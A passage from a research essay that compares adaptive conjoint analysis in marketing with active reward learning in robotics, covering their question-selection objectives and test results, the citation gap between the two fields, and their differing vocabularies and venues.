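Let p_j be the predicted probability of answer j. In the polyhedral method, if every point in a region of size V is equally likely, then p_j is also the share of the region that is consistent with answer j. That answer comes with probability p_j and leaves a region of size p_jV. The expected size after the question is therefore

Σ p_j × p_jV = V Σ p_j²

In volume removal, p_j is the logit probability of answer j, averaged over the distribution of weights. Answer j comes with probability p_j and removes 1 − p_j, so the expected removal is

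Σ p_j(1 − p_j) = 1 − Σ p_j²

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues used this average in *Asking Easy Questions* in 2019. For each question, they add up the probability of each answer over a sample of M weight vectors, square each total, and add the squares, which gives M² Σ p_j². The robot asks the question with the smallest sum. Since M is the same for every question, this minimises Σ p_j², as Toubia and colleagues did 15 years earlier.

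In the bag example, offering the light bag for $40 more splits the region 50/50, so 800 of the original 1,600, or 0.50, remains whichever answer the buyer gives. If the light bag is $16 more instead, the buyer would choose it in 80% of the region. The expected size of the remaining region is then 0.8 × 1,280 + 0.2 × 320 = 1,088, or 0.68 of the original.

| Predicted split | Expected share left (Σ p_j²) | Expected share removed | Smaller possible removal |
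|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60/40 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 80/20 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 95/5 | 0.905 | 0.095 | 0.05 |

The last column shows the 2017 objective, which is the guaranteed removal. Its scores differ from the average removal, but the ranking is the same, because with two answers both removals shrink as the split becomes less even. With three answers the rankings can differ. A 50/50/0 split has a larger guaranteed removal than a 55/25/20 split (0.50 against 0.45), but the 55/25/20 split leaves less on average (0.405 against 0.50). This does not happen in the 2017 method, because it only compares pairs.

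The match requires the answer probabilities to add up to 1, as they do under the logit model. Bıyık and Sadigh also describe a shortcut for faster sampling that sets the probability of the favoured answer to 1 and leaves the other above zero. The two then add up to more than 1, so the algebra above does not hold exactly.

The methods also differ in practice. Sadigh and colleagues search for the question with the best score. Toubia and colleagues use the score to justify choice balance but never calculate it, and instead construct questions that should be roughly balanced. So the two methods could start from the same information, pursue the same objective and still ask different questions.

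### Errors, symmetry and trajectories

The 2004 method assumes that answers contain no errors while it chooses questions. Suppose a buyer values lightness at $45 but clicks the heavy bag by mistake when the light one costs $40 more. The algorithm discards every value above $40, and no later answer can restore them. In the 2017 method, a surprising answer makes some weights less likely without eliminating them, so later answers can correct a mistake.

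Errors also change the predicted split. If 80% of the probability favours the light bag, but buyers pick their preferred option only 88% of the time, the predicted split is 73/27 instead of 80/20, and Σ p_j² falls from 0.68 to 0.60. A balanced question still scores 0.50, however often people make mistakes. Volume removal can therefore give the same score to a question on which people firmly disagree and one that everybody answers at random. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues fixed this flaw by switching to expected information gain.

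Volume removal has no counterpart to the symmetry criterion. It gives the same score to the question about a lighter bag for $40 and the one about a phone holder for $30. In the extreme case, ten balanced questions about the holder would shrink the region by a factor of 1,024 while leaving the value of lightness anywhere between $0 and $80. A search that chose among tied questions at random would be unlikely to do this badly, but nothing in the objective prevents it. Sadigh and colleagues proved that choosing the best question one at a time cannot remove far less volume than the best possible sequence, but this does not ensure that every weight becomes accurate.

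The methods differ most in how they construct the options. A conjoint researcher can combine the listed levels freely, and the polyhedral method picks the best combination with a standard algorithm for fitting items into a budget. A roboticist cannot pick a trajectory's features directly, because the features have to come from movements that are physically possible. For example, a car can stay in its lane, keep its speed and avoid a swerving neighbour only if some possible movement does all three.

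Sadigh and colleagues therefore search over the starting positions, the other vehicles' actions and two sequences of controls for the user's car, which together determine the trajectories. A model of the car's dynamics turns each sequence of controls into a trajectory, so every candidate obeys those dynamics. The computer then adjusts the starting positions and controls step by step to increase the volume removed. This search is slow enough that the user has to wait between questions, so Bıyık and Sadigh later generated questions in batches.

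### How the 2007 method added errors and priors

Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, brought the conjoint method much closer to the later robotics one. They noticed that the 2004 algorithm was a special case of Bayesian updating. The algorithm assumes a uniform prior over the starting polyhedron and gives each answer a probability of 1 under partworths that agree with it and 0 under all others, but both assumptions can be relaxed.

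To allow for errors, they suppose that a respondent picks the best of J options with probability c and each of the others with probability (1 − c)/(J − 1). After a balanced question, the distribution is a mixture of two uniform distributions. The new, smaller polyhedron gets weight m and the old one gets weight 1 − m, where

m = (Jc − 1)/(J − 1)

With two options and c = 0.88, m is 0.76, which leaves the old polyhedron a weight of 0.24. If the buyer rejects the light bag at $40 more, half of that weight still lies above $40. Values above $40 therefore have a total probability of 0.12, equal to the chance of a mistake, and values below $40 have 0.88.

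Each answer doubles the number of polyhedra, because the algorithm has to consider both trusting the answer and ignoring it. Sixteen answers produce 65,536 polyhedra. In a live survey, the researchers limited the calculation to one second, starting with the polyhedra that had the most weight. They also had to redefine the longest axis for a mixture of polyhedra, and chose the direction that best summarises the longest axes of them all, weighted by their importance.

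Mixtures can also represent prior knowledge. The researchers approximated a normal distribution by nesting boxes of different sizes around its mean. Another prior used information about how important each attribute was to the population.

This error model, like the one Pallone and colleagues later used, is cruder than the logit because it ignores how close the options are. Toubia and colleagues tested whether this mattered by generating simulated answers from a logit model, in which closeness does affect errors, and found that accuracy barely changed over a wide range of values for c. By 2007, conjoint researchers therefore had a method that used a probability distribution over one person's partworths to choose balanced questions for that person, while allowing for errors and prior knowledge.

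### What the tests found

The 2004 paper used a simulation to compare its polyhedral method with random questions, a standard orthogonal design and "aggregate customization", which improves a questionnaire using other people's answers from a pretest. It crossed these four ways of choosing questions with two levels of response accuracy, two levels of variation between respondents and two methods of estimation. For every combination, 1,000 simulated respondents each answered 16 questions with four options per question.

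The table shows how often the estimates predicted a respondent's favourite in new sets of products. These estimates come from hierarchical Bayes, a method that improves each person's partworths by using data from the other respondents.

| Response accuracy | Variation between people | Random | Orthogonal | Customized | Polyhedral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 53.8% | 54.0% | 54.8% | 52.7% |
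| Low | Low | 42.1% | 43.8% | 42.3% | 41.8% |
| High | High | 62.7% | 59.0% | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| High | Low | 75.0% | 66.8% | 61.2% | 76.1% |

Polyhedral questions were best, or statistically tied for best, when answers were accurate. When answers were unreliable, polyhedral questions had the lowest hit rate in both rows, though the differences were small. Toubia and colleagues concluded that adapting the questions may be a mistake in that situation, because each new question depends on earlier errors.

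Even with accurate answers, random questions did almost as well under hierarchical Bayes. The advantage over random questions was larger when the researchers estimated each person's partworths from that person's answers alone (70.4% against 63.2% when people were similar, and 63.6% against 58.4% when they varied). These larger gaps are probably more relevant to robotics, because a robot learning from one user has no other respondents' answers to use.

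The survey of 354 potential students of executive education tested whether the method could work with real people. Each answered 12 questions, and 95% of those who started this part finished it. If the questions were perfectly balanced, the estimate after six questions should match all six of those answers and a quarter of the remaining six, or 62.5% overall. The observed figures followed this prediction almost exactly throughout the questionnaire. This is good evidence that the questions were balanced, but not that the estimates were accurate, because the university needed a single method, so the researchers had nothing to compare it with.

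The 2007 paper made the missing comparison in simulations, where a method that allowed for errors did at least as well as the 2004 method in all 16 conditions and significantly better in nine. The researchers then surveyed 2,255 wine enthusiasts in the United States, Australia and New Zealand about corks and screw caps. Each respondent answered two sets of questions, each chosen by a different method, and later ranked six cases of wine for a lottery. Many could win the wine, but Australian law prevented respondents there from receiving it.

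In Australia and New Zealand, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.483 for the probabilistic method and 0.449 for aggregate customization. In the United States, the correlations were 0.300 and 0.293. Across all the panels, the difference was not quite significant at the 5% level. The main experiment did not compare the probabilistic method with the 2004 version, but a programming error assigned 204 Australians to that comparison. The probabilistic method did better among them, though not significantly.

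*Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), a doctoral dissertation that includes the volume-removal work, describes simulated tests of learning how someone wants a car to drive, using five features: staying on the road, staying in lane, keeping speed, keeping a straight heading and avoiding collisions. An ideal simulated user compared trajectories according to hidden true weights on these features. Sadigh measured success by the average cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weights, which starts at 0 and reaches 1 when they point in the same direction.

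The method did significantly better than two alternatives. One chose the best question from a list prepared in advance. The other drew two weight vectors at random from the current distribution and showed the best trajectory for each.

That second alternative closely resembles the last step of the polyhedral method, which also takes two possible sets of preferences and finds the best option for each. But Toubia and colleagues take the two sets from opposite ends of the longest axis and use the budget to balance the options. Sadigh's result therefore shows that volume removal beats choosing the two sets at random, but not whether it beats choosing them carefully.

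In the user study, people each answered ten questions and then rated driving behaviour on a seven-point scale. They preferred trajectories based on the learned weights to those based on altered weights. But most users ended up with very similar weights, so Sadigh concluded that the study had not yet shown that people could personalise the car's driving. She attributed this to limitations of the features and the simulator.

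### How much of the 2017 method was new?

Toubia and colleagues had already derived the 2017 paper's objective in 2004, for questions with any number of options, and by 2007 they had added a probability distribution, response errors and priors. A conjoint researcher would have recognised most of the 2017 paper's approach to selecting questions, and might have asked why it had no symmetry criterion.

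Constructing trajectories was new relative to this conjoint work, and it solved a problem that marketers did not have. Sadigh and colleagues call their complex, continuous queries a novel aspect of their work. They also used the logit model when selecting questions, whereas the 2007 method used a constant error rate, and they proved a bound on how many questions their method needs.

In one of the dissertation's experiments, Sadigh let the algorithms choose differences in features directly instead of producing real trajectories, which is close to how conjoint researchers combine product attributes. Choosing questions actively still helped, but constructing them from scratch no longer beat picking from a prepared list. Constructing questions was therefore an advance specific to robots and other systems whose options have to obey dynamics. For options that a researcher can freely assemble from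 features, the conjoint literature already had a method with the same objective and a safeguard against lopsided cuts.

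## How often do the two literatures cite each other?

Nobody appears to have published a count of citations between conjoint analysis and active reward learning, so the evidence has to come from individual reference lists. In those lists, reward-learning papers cite the choice theory behind conjoint analysis and occasionally choice experiments from health and environmental economics. They don't cite the marketing research on adaptive questions, which is the part of conjoint analysis closest to active reward learning.

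### The nearest thing to a count

Teichert and Shehu (2010) mapped the conjoint literature from 1960 to 2006 in *Investigating Research Streams of Conjoint Analysis*. They searched the Social Science Citation Index, a database of journal articles and the works they cite, for the word "conjoint" and got 1,510 results. They narrowed the search terms, which left 807 articles, then checked the excluded results and restored 88 that used conjoint analysis. The final 895 articles had 589 first authors and came from 309 journals.

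Teichert and Shehu mainly used co-citation analysis, which counts how often later articles cite two works together. If many articles cite both, the two works are probably related, even if neither cites the other. Teichert and Shehu used these counts to sort the most-cited works into seven research streams. The same technique could show whether anyone uses conjoint analysis and reward learning together.

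Business accounted for 27% of the articles, management for 14% and economics for 13%. Computer science was not among the ten largest categories. The smallest of the ten, environmental studies, had 38 articles, so computer science can have had no more than that. (The ten categories add up to exactly 895, although the study reports 109 fields, so these figures may not be precise.)

This is weak evidence of a gap because an index of social-science journals leaves out most computer science, especially the conference papers in which machine-learning researchers publish much of their work. The study also ends too early, since conjoint researchers had very little reward learning to cite before 2011, when two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning. Kaufmann and colleagues trace modern reinforcement learning from human feedback to that work.

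The study is still useful for its list of the ten authors whom conjoint articles cite most. Paul Green comes first with 1,375 citations. Jordan Louviere has 424, the health economist Mandy Ryan 323 and R. Duncan Luce 294. Reward-learning papers also cite some of these authors.

### Five complete reference lists

Showing that a paper doesn't cite the other literature requires checking its whole reference list. The table covers five complete lists, three from reward learning and two from conjoint analysis. The later of the two conjoint papers, *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Sauré and Vielma, 2019), extends the polyhedral method of Toubia and colleagues.

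| Work | Year | Entries | Closest work it cites | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toubia and colleagues | 2007 | 17 | Robust estimation for conjoint analysis | The 2004 machine-learning paper on conjoint analysis |
| Sauré and Vielma | 2019 | 56 | Six papers on machine-learning methods for conjoint analysis | Reward learning |
| Bıyık and colleagues | 2019 | 48 | Choice theory and two papers on preference elicitation | Adaptive conjoint analysis |
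| Kaufmann and colleagues | 2023 | Several hundred | Choice theory and choice experiments | Adaptive conjoint analysis |
| Merker and colleagues | 2026 | 33 | Bradley and Terry's model of paired comparisons | Conjoint analysis |

This sample is small and chosen by hand, so it can't give a citation rate. Even in a random sample, three reward-learning papers without a conjoint citation would prove little. If a quarter of all such papers cited adaptive conjoint analysis, there would still be a 42% chance that none of the three did. Judging by these reference lists, citing conjoint work is probably not routine, but it could still be fairly common. A larger sample should include the 2017 papers by Sadigh and colleagues and by Paul Christiano and colleagues, since later researchers treat them as starting points.

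There is even less evidence from the conjoint side. Toubia and colleagues published in 2007, before there was a reward-learning literature to cite, so only Sauré and Vielma's reference list can indicate whether conjoint researchers read that literature.

### What the robotics paper took from choice theory

Bıyık and colleagues use the logit choice model for people's choices between trajectories. To support it, they cite Luce's book, an article on the neuroscience of decisions, a study of how children infer other people's preferences, and *Discrete Choice Analysis*, a textbook on travel demand by Moshe Ben-Akiva and Steven Lerman.

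The textbook is closely connected to conjoint analysis. Ben-Akiva, who co-wrote it, later wrote a review of choice-based conjoint analysis with McFadden and Train. But Bıyık and colleagues describe the support for their model as coming from "neuroscience and psychology", without mentioning economics or marketing.

They borrowed something more specific from K. S. Krishnan's *Incorporating Thresholds of Indifference in Probabilistic Choice Models*, published in 1977. The ordinary logit model makes a person choose even when they can barely see a difference. Krishnan added a threshold, δ, which represents the smallest difference a person notices. Bıyık and colleagues used it to add an "About Equal" answer to their questions. The probability of choosing option A over B becomes

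P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − (U(A) − U(B))))

and the same formula with A and B exchanged gives P(B). The remaining probability goes to "About Equal":

P(equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

When δ is zero, P(equal) is zero and the model reduces to the ordinary logit model. In the coffee-carrying example, the slow trajectory's reward was 2 higher than the fast one's, so under the ordinary model the user picked it 88% of the time. With δ set to 1, the user picks the slow trajectory 73% of the time, the fast one 5% of the time, and "About Equal" 22% of the time. If the two rewards are the same and δ is still 1, the user picks "About Equal" 46% of the time and each trajectory 27% of the time.

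The idea borrowed from 1977 seems to have been useful. In simulations of four robotics tasks, Bıyık and colleagues counted how often simulated users picked the worse trajectory. When questions were chosen by information gain, adding an "About Equal" option cut the average number of wrong answers per task from between 2.8 and 3.5 to between 1.1 and 1.7. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the simulated users followed the threshold model and gave between 6 and 9 "About Equal" answers, which could not count as wrong. But the robot also learned the reward weights better with the extra option, even when it had to estimate the user's threshold.

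Krishnan's article appeared in *Management Science*, one of the ten journals that conjoint articles cite most, according to Teichert and Shehu. In 2013 the same journal published *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, in which Olivier Toubia and colleagues described an adaptive method for measuring people's attitudes to time and risk. Bıyık and colleagues cite Krishnan's article on the form of the answer, which was then 42 years old, but not the 2013 article on choosing the questions, which was then six years old.

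### A survey that cites conjoint researchers but not adaptive conjoint

The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues gives the broadest view of what reward-learning researchers read, because it covers hundreds of works on learning from human feedback. It cites Thurstone's 1927 paper, Bradley and Terry, Luce, and Kenneth Train's standard textbook on discrete choice. It also cites research on how people construct their preferences while answering questions, and general textbooks on surveys and psychological measurement.

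The survey's closest citations to conjoint analysis are two works on choice experiments. One is *Using Discrete Choice Experiments to Value Health and Health Care*, a 2008 book that Mandy Ryan co-edited. The other is a 2012 article by Brett Day and colleagues about surveys that ask the same person to make many choices. It examines whether the answers depend on the order of the questions and on whether people know in advance which choices are coming. Two of Day's coauthors, Louviere and Richard Carson, had argued two years earlier that discrete choice experiments are not conjoint analysis.

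The survey therefore cites work by Luce, Louviere and Ryan, three of the ten authors whom conjoint articles cite most. Marketers who call any designed choice survey "conjoint" would count this as citing conjoint analysis, but Louviere would not. Either way, the survey cites nothing on adaptive conjoint questions and nothing by Toubia, although it has a whole section on active learning.

Kaufmann and colleagues' survey also includes economists' choice models through theoretical work. It describes a 2023 method by Zihao Li and colleagues that learns rewards from recorded behaviour using a dynamic discrete choice model. The economist John Rust developed that model in 1987 to study when a bus company's maintenance manager replaced engines. The manager weighed the cost of a new engine now against the risk of a breakdown later, so the model infers preferences from a series of decisions, each of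 which affects the next. Reinforcement learning deals with the same kind of decision, so Rust's model is more directly useful to it than a model of single purchases.

The survey's omissions may reflect its scope rather than ignorance of the missing work. It concentrates on research published after 2017 and leaves most earlier work to a previous survey. Paul Weng, who co-wrote it, had also written two papers with Paolo Viappiani, whose 2010 work on choosing questions is among the closest links between the two fields. The survey cites both joint papers but not the 2010 work. Weng may well have known about that work and thought it outside the survey's scope.

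Kaufmann and colleagues end by advising researchers to take human psychology seriously and to "learn from other related fields that already studied such issues extensively." They cite some work from such fields themselves.

### What the conjoint papers cite

Sauré and Vielma replaced the polyhedron of possible partworths with an ellipsoid. They approximate what the researcher knows by a normal distribution, whose contours are ellipsoids, and update it after each answer. The method can then account for response error without tracking the thousands of polyhedra that the 2007 method could produce. The normal approximation also makes the method resemble the Bayesian methods in robotics much more closely.

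Sauré and Vielma cite six papers that apply machine learning to consumer preferences, including *Active Machine Learning for Consideration Heuristics*, Dzyabura and Hauser's 2011 paper on buyers who use rules of thumb. Two others use support vector machines, which separate examples into classes by drawing the widest possible boundary between them. Five of the six appeared in *Marketing Science*, so Sauré and Vielma could have found them without reading computer-science journals. Abernethy and colleagues published the sixth in an engineering journal, but two of them were established conjoint researchers.

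The list also includes an entry on computerised exams that choose the next problem according to the candidate's earlier answers. Two other entries, Richard Bellman's *Dynamic Programming* (1957) and Warren Powell's *Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2007), cover sequential decisions and contain much of the mathematics behind reinforcement learning. Sauré and Vielma cite these foundations but not the work on learning rewards from people. The robotics paper by Bıyık and colleagues has a similar gap, citing the foundations of choice modelling but not the conjoint methods built on them.

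Timing does not fully explain the second omission. Sauré and Vielma give December 31, 2018 as the date they consulted a software website, so they were still revising their references about 17 months after Sadigh and colleagues presented volume removal. But they had probably settled the main ideas well before then, and authors rarely search a new field for a final revision.

Toubia and colleagues cited fewer works in 2007, and a larger share came from their own field. Most of the 17 entries are from marketing or management journals. The others include a book on stochastic search and a web page about New Zealand's use of screw caps, which was relevant to their survey of wine drinkers. The only entry with a strong connection to machine learning is *Generalized Robust Conjoint Estimation*, by Theodoros Evgeniou and colleagues, and it too came from a marketing journal, *Marketing Science*.

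### Machine learning meets conjoint analysis

Some researchers did work across the two fields. In 2004, Olivier Chapelle and Zaid Harchaoui presented *A Machine Learning Approach to Conjoint Analysis* at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference. They proposed two algorithms for choice-based conjoint, aiming to use machine-learning tools to estimate consumer preferences accurately and in less time.

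The problem suits machine learning because each choice can become a labelled example. A buyer might choose between a light bag for $100 and a heavy one for $70. Subtracting the second bag's attributes from the first's gives a difference of minus half a kilogram and plus $30. The buyer's answer labels that difference as positive or negative. With enough labelled differences, a standard classification algorithm can look for attribute weights that give chosen products higher scores than rejected ones. Developers train reward models for language models in much the same way, except that a neural network replaces the weighted sum and the options are pieces of text.

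Chapelle and Harchaoui presented the conjoint problem to machine-learning researchers 13 years before the reward-learning papers of 2017. But their paper focused on estimating preferences from answers, which made it less relevant to researchers who wanted to choose the questions. None of the complete reference lists from Toubia and colleagues, Sauré and Vielma, Bıyık and colleagues, or Kaufmann and colleagues includes it.

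Jacob Abernethy, Evgeniou, Toubia and the machine-learning researcher Jean-Philippe Vert addressed the choice of questions in *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires* (2008). They wanted an adaptive method that avoided the main weakness of the 2004 polyhedral method, its sensitivity to mistaken answers.

They estimated partworths by balancing two aims, fitting the answers so far and keeping the weights small. The second aim, called regularisation, stops one odd answer from pulling the estimate too far. The next question then had to meet two conditions:

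- According to the current estimate, its options should have nearly equal utility.
- The options should differ in the direction about which earlier answers reveal least.

The second condition does the same work as the symmetry criterion of the polyhedral method, which volume removal lacks.

Abernethy and colleagues tested their questionnaires in simulations and in an online survey of about 500 people, and reported that the questionnaires beat existing methods in most cases. Sauré and Vielma cite the paper, but Bıyık and colleagues and Kaufmann and colleagues do not, even though it deals with adaptive questions, human error and machine learning together.

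### Preference elicitation in artificial intelligence

A second group of researchers approached the problem from artificial intelligence. They worked on preference elicitation, which means asking users questions so that a program can recommend something to them or decide for them. Their recommender systems had to choose among products with many attributes, which conjoint researchers also studied, but were meant to serve one user at a time rather than forecast a market.

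In *Real-time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2010), Shengbo Guo and Scott Sanner wanted a method that could respond immediately, handle many attributes, ask easy questions and tolerate mistakes. They adapted TrueSkill, which Microsoft had developed to rate players of online games. TrueSkill represents a player's skill by a normal distribution and updates it after each match. Guo and Sanner did the same for the values of attributes, treating a comparison between two products as a match. Each update needs only a short formula, so the user does not have to wait for the computer to draw thousands of samples.

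In the same year, Viappiani and Craig Boutilier published *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, which valued a question by how much its answer should improve the program's recommendation. This quantity, called the expected value of information, is usually slow to calculate because the program has to work out the best recommendation after every possible answer to every possible question.

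Viappiani and Boutilier found their shortcut by comparing two tasks. In the first, a program picks a set of products and the user takes their favourite. In the second, the program picks a set of products to ask the user about, then makes a recommendation. They proved that, under broad conditions and without response error, the best set for the first task is also a best set for the second. The program can therefore choose its question by solving the first task, which is much easier.

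The laptop-bag company's two types of buyer are equally likely, and both give the heavy, cheap bag a utility of 3. The light, expensive bag has a utility of 5 for the first type and 1 for the second. If the company must recommend a bag without asking, either bag gives an average utility of 3. If it offers both bags and lets buyers choose, the first type gets 5 and the second gets 3, for an average of 4. Asking buyers which bag they prefer and then recommending it gives the same average, so the question is worth 1 unit of utility. If buyers pick the worse bag 12% of the time and the company still recommends their pick, the average falls to 3.76 and the question is worth 0.76.

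Viappiani and Boutilier also studied how their result changes when people make mistakes, using both the logit model and a constant error rate. The 2007 polyhedral method had also used a constant error rate, so by then both literatures dealt with much the same problem of learning uncertain weights from adaptive choices among several products when the answers are unreliable.

Bıyık and colleagues cite both of the 2010 papers, which is the clearest link from reward learning to this older work. They mention Guo and Sanner when discussing "About Equal" answers, and cite both papers as examples of work using the logit model. But neither paper is among the sixteen works they cite on how to select questions, although that was the main subject of both. Citations can therefore also overstate how much one field has learned from another.

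Boutilier also worked on reward learning. Kaufmann and colleagues list two papers he wrote with Kevin Regan, in 2009 and 2011, on decision problems with an unknown reward function. In the 2009 paper, the program asks the user questions to reduce its regret, the most it could lose by acting on a wrong estimate of the rewards. He also co-wrote a 2023 paper that used human feedback to train a text-to-image system.

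### Two bridges from operations research

Pallone and colleagues made the most direct connection between the two literatures in 2017, drawing on both conjoint analysis and machine learning. Their objective was expected information gain, which Bıyık and colleagues proposed for robots two years later. Both papers cite MacKay and Houlsby, but the later one does not cite the earlier one.

In 2020 Phebe Vayanos and colleagues took a more cautious approach. Their program keeps the set of preferences that fit the user's answers so far, as the polyhedral method does, without assigning probabilities to them. It then chooses questions that lead to a good recommendation even in the worst case within that set. They tested it on data about homelessness services, simulating how a program could learn what policymakers want from a system for allocating scarce housing. This use is closer to reward learning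 than to market research, because the answers would guide a decision procedure that affects other people.

The next table shows which of these papers appear in the three complete lists that are recent enough to cite most of them.

| Bridging paper | Bıyık and colleagues | Sauré and Vielma | Kaufmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapelle and Harchaoui, 2004 | No | No | No |
| Abernethy and colleagues, 2008 | No | Yes | No |
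| Guo and Sanner, 2010 | Yes | No | No |
| Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010 | Yes | No | No |
| Pallone and colleagues, 2017 | No | No | No |
| Vayanos and colleagues, 2020 | Not yet published | Not yet published | No |

No paper in the table appears in more than one list. The conjoint researchers cite the bridging paper that Toubia and Evgeniou co-wrote, and the roboticists cite the two that came from artificial intelligence. Each field seems to have noticed the bridging papers that came from its own side, so even these papers did little to connect the two fields. With only three lists, this could be chance, but it fits the idea that researchers mostly find related work through people and journals they already know.

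### Recent papers that cite both

Some newer papers cite both literatures. The earliest of three examples is *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2023), which concerns rules for adjusting a patient's treatment over time to suit the patient's preferences. A patient may, for instance, accept a less effective drug to avoid side effects. Setting such rules requires a way to measure preferences, and it requires reinforcement learning because each treatment affects the later ones. The paper cites Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper, two reports on good practice in conjoint analysis from a professional society for health economics, and Chaloner and Verdinelli's review of Bayesian experimental design.

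Health research is one field where the two literatures could plausibly connect. Two health categories together accounted for 15% of the articles that Teichert and Shehu studied, more than economics. The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues also cites a book on health care among its sources on choice experiments.

*Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) cites both literatures in studying choice under risk. A von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function describes how someone chooses between gambles, and can represent a preference for a certain $40 over an even chance of $100. The paper's references include two papers by Toubia and colleagues on polyhedral methods, Viappiani and Boutilier's work on choosing questions, and two theoretical papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback.

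One of those theoretical papers, by Banghua Zhu and colleagues, would look familiar to a conjoint researcher. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, it combines a weighted-sum reward with the Bradley-Terry model, as choice-based conjoint usually does. Zhu and colleagues show that a machine can fail if it chooses whatever scores highest under the best estimate of the weights. It does better if it finds each plan's lowest score under any weights reasonably consistent with the answers, then picks the plan whose lowest score is highest. The guaranteed limit on its losses shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about four times as many answers.

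*Agentic-Priors* (2026) cites two conjoint papers, the 2004 polyhedral paper and Sauré and Vielma's paper on the ellipsoidal method, along with two papers on tailoring language models to individual users' preferences. It uses a language model to supply a prior for new users, because a program knows nothing about them before their first answer. Conjoint researchers had faced the same cold-start problem when they used population data to choose a respondent's first questions.

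These three papers show that a researcher can find both literatures. They don't show that the gap is closing, because someone looking for papers that cite both could find three even if such papers weren't becoming more common. All three start from a practical problem of measuring preferences, in medicine, under risk or for new users. A better sign of change would be a reward-learning paper that cites adaptive conjoint analysis where it explains how to choose the next question.

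## Do separate venues and vocabularies explain the gap?

Separate venues and vocabularies probably explain much of the gap. A researcher in either field can follow its conferences, search with its terms and never come across the other field's work. But some authors crossed both barriers, so this can't be the whole explanation. No author on either side appears to have said why they left the other literature out, so any cause has to be inferred from what they published.

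### Two vocabularies

Most technical terms in one field have a counterpart in the other.

| Conjoint analysis | Active reward learning |
|---|---|
| Partworth | Reward weight |
| Choice set, choice task | Query |
| Scale factor | Rationality coefficient |
| Respondent | User, or annotator (approximate) |
| Choice balance | Volume removal (approximate) |
| Efficient design | Active learning (approximate) |
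| Heterogeneity | Personalisation (approximate) |
| Latent classes | Multimodal reward (approximate) |

A partworth and a reward weight are the same number when a feature is either present or absent. For a measured quantity, such as clearance in centimetres, one reward weight replaces several partworths.

The approximate pairs of terms can mislead. An annotator is usually paid to compare a language model's outputs according to written guidelines, whereas a respondent reports their own taste. Choice balance is a property of a question, while volume removal is a score that, for two options, is highest when the question has that property. Active learning is closer to adaptive conjoint analysis than to efficient design, which researchers often fix in advance. Heterogeneity means that people differ, while personalisation means adjusting a system to suit one person.

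The two fields use different names for a similar idea, a model that combines a few sets of weights. In the proceedings of its 2007 conference, Sawtooth Software (2008) summarises a talk by Jay Magidson and Jeroen Vermunt on latent class models, which sort respondents into segments with different partworths. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), Bıyık's doctoral thesis, represents a "multimodal" reward as a mixture of several simpler reward functions. A search for one field's term would miss work that uses only the other's.

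Some terms, such as "choice set", have different meanings in the two fields. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats many kinds of human behaviour as choices from a set of options, even when nobody has listed the options. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies this idea to an emergency stop button, where the "choice set" is halting the robot or letting it continue. A marketer searching for the term would not expect this usage.

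The vocabularies have started to overlap. The 2026 paper uses "choice set", "reward weights" and "Bradley–Terry" within a few lines of each other. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) uses the economists' term "logit choice model" in a study of robots whose users share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. *ConjointNet* (2025) applies representation learning, in which a neural network learns its own features, to choice-based conjoint surveys, and reports better predictions than traditional conjoint analysis on two public datasets. Vocabulary therefore explains what researchers missed in 2017 better than it explains what they miss now.

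### What a keyword search would find

The 2004 paper on polyhedral methods and the 2017 paper on volume removal make a good test because their objectives rank two-option questions in the same order. Their titles, *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia and colleagues) and *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh and colleagues), share only the word "based". The abstracts share ordinary research words such as "algorithm" and "test", but not the words someone would search for.

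| Search term | In the 2004 title or abstract? | In the 2017 title or abstract? |
|---|---|---|
| Conjoint | Yes | No |
| Partworth | Yes | No |
| Respondent | Yes | No |
| Choice | Yes | No |
| Adaptive | Yes | No |
| Preference | No | Yes |
| Reward | No | Yes |
| Query | No | Yes |
| Active learning | No | Yes |

"Preference" is the most surprising entry, since both papers are about measuring preferences. The free working-paper version of the 2004 article has a different abstract, but the word is missing there too. It does appear in the body of the article, which also has a footnote on how equally likely answers maximise entropy, a term any machine-learning researcher would recognise. A full-text search could therefore find the paper, but searching for a word as common as "preference" would also return a huge number of others.

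Official keywords would not have helped researchers connect the two fields. One index lists the 2003 companion paper by Toubia and colleagues under "innovation, measurement, e-commerce". In another, the only keyword for the 2017 paper by Sadigh and colleagues is 1545126, which looks like a grant number. The 2019 paper by Bıyık and colleagues has more useful keywords, "Human-Robot Interaction, Reward Learning, Active Learning", but they all come from the reward-learning side.

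A robotics researcher could have reached the marketing literature in two steps, by finding one paper through its keywords and then searching for a term in its introduction. In February 2017, five months before the volume-removal paper, Pallone and colleagues released a paper with both "conjoint analysis" and "active learning" among its keywords. Its introduction gives the marketers' name for the problem, adaptive choice-based conjoint analysis. It probably came out too late to influence the volume-removal paper, but not the one that Bıyık and colleagues published two years later with the same objective.

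### Where each field publishes

The two fields also have different journals and meetings.

| | Conjoint analysis | Active reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| Journals | *Journal of Marketing Research*, *Marketing Science*, transport journals | *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, robotics journals |
| Conferences | Marketing Science Conference, Sawtooth Software Conference | Robotics: Science and Systems, Conference on Robot Learning, and conferences on human-robot interaction and machine learning |

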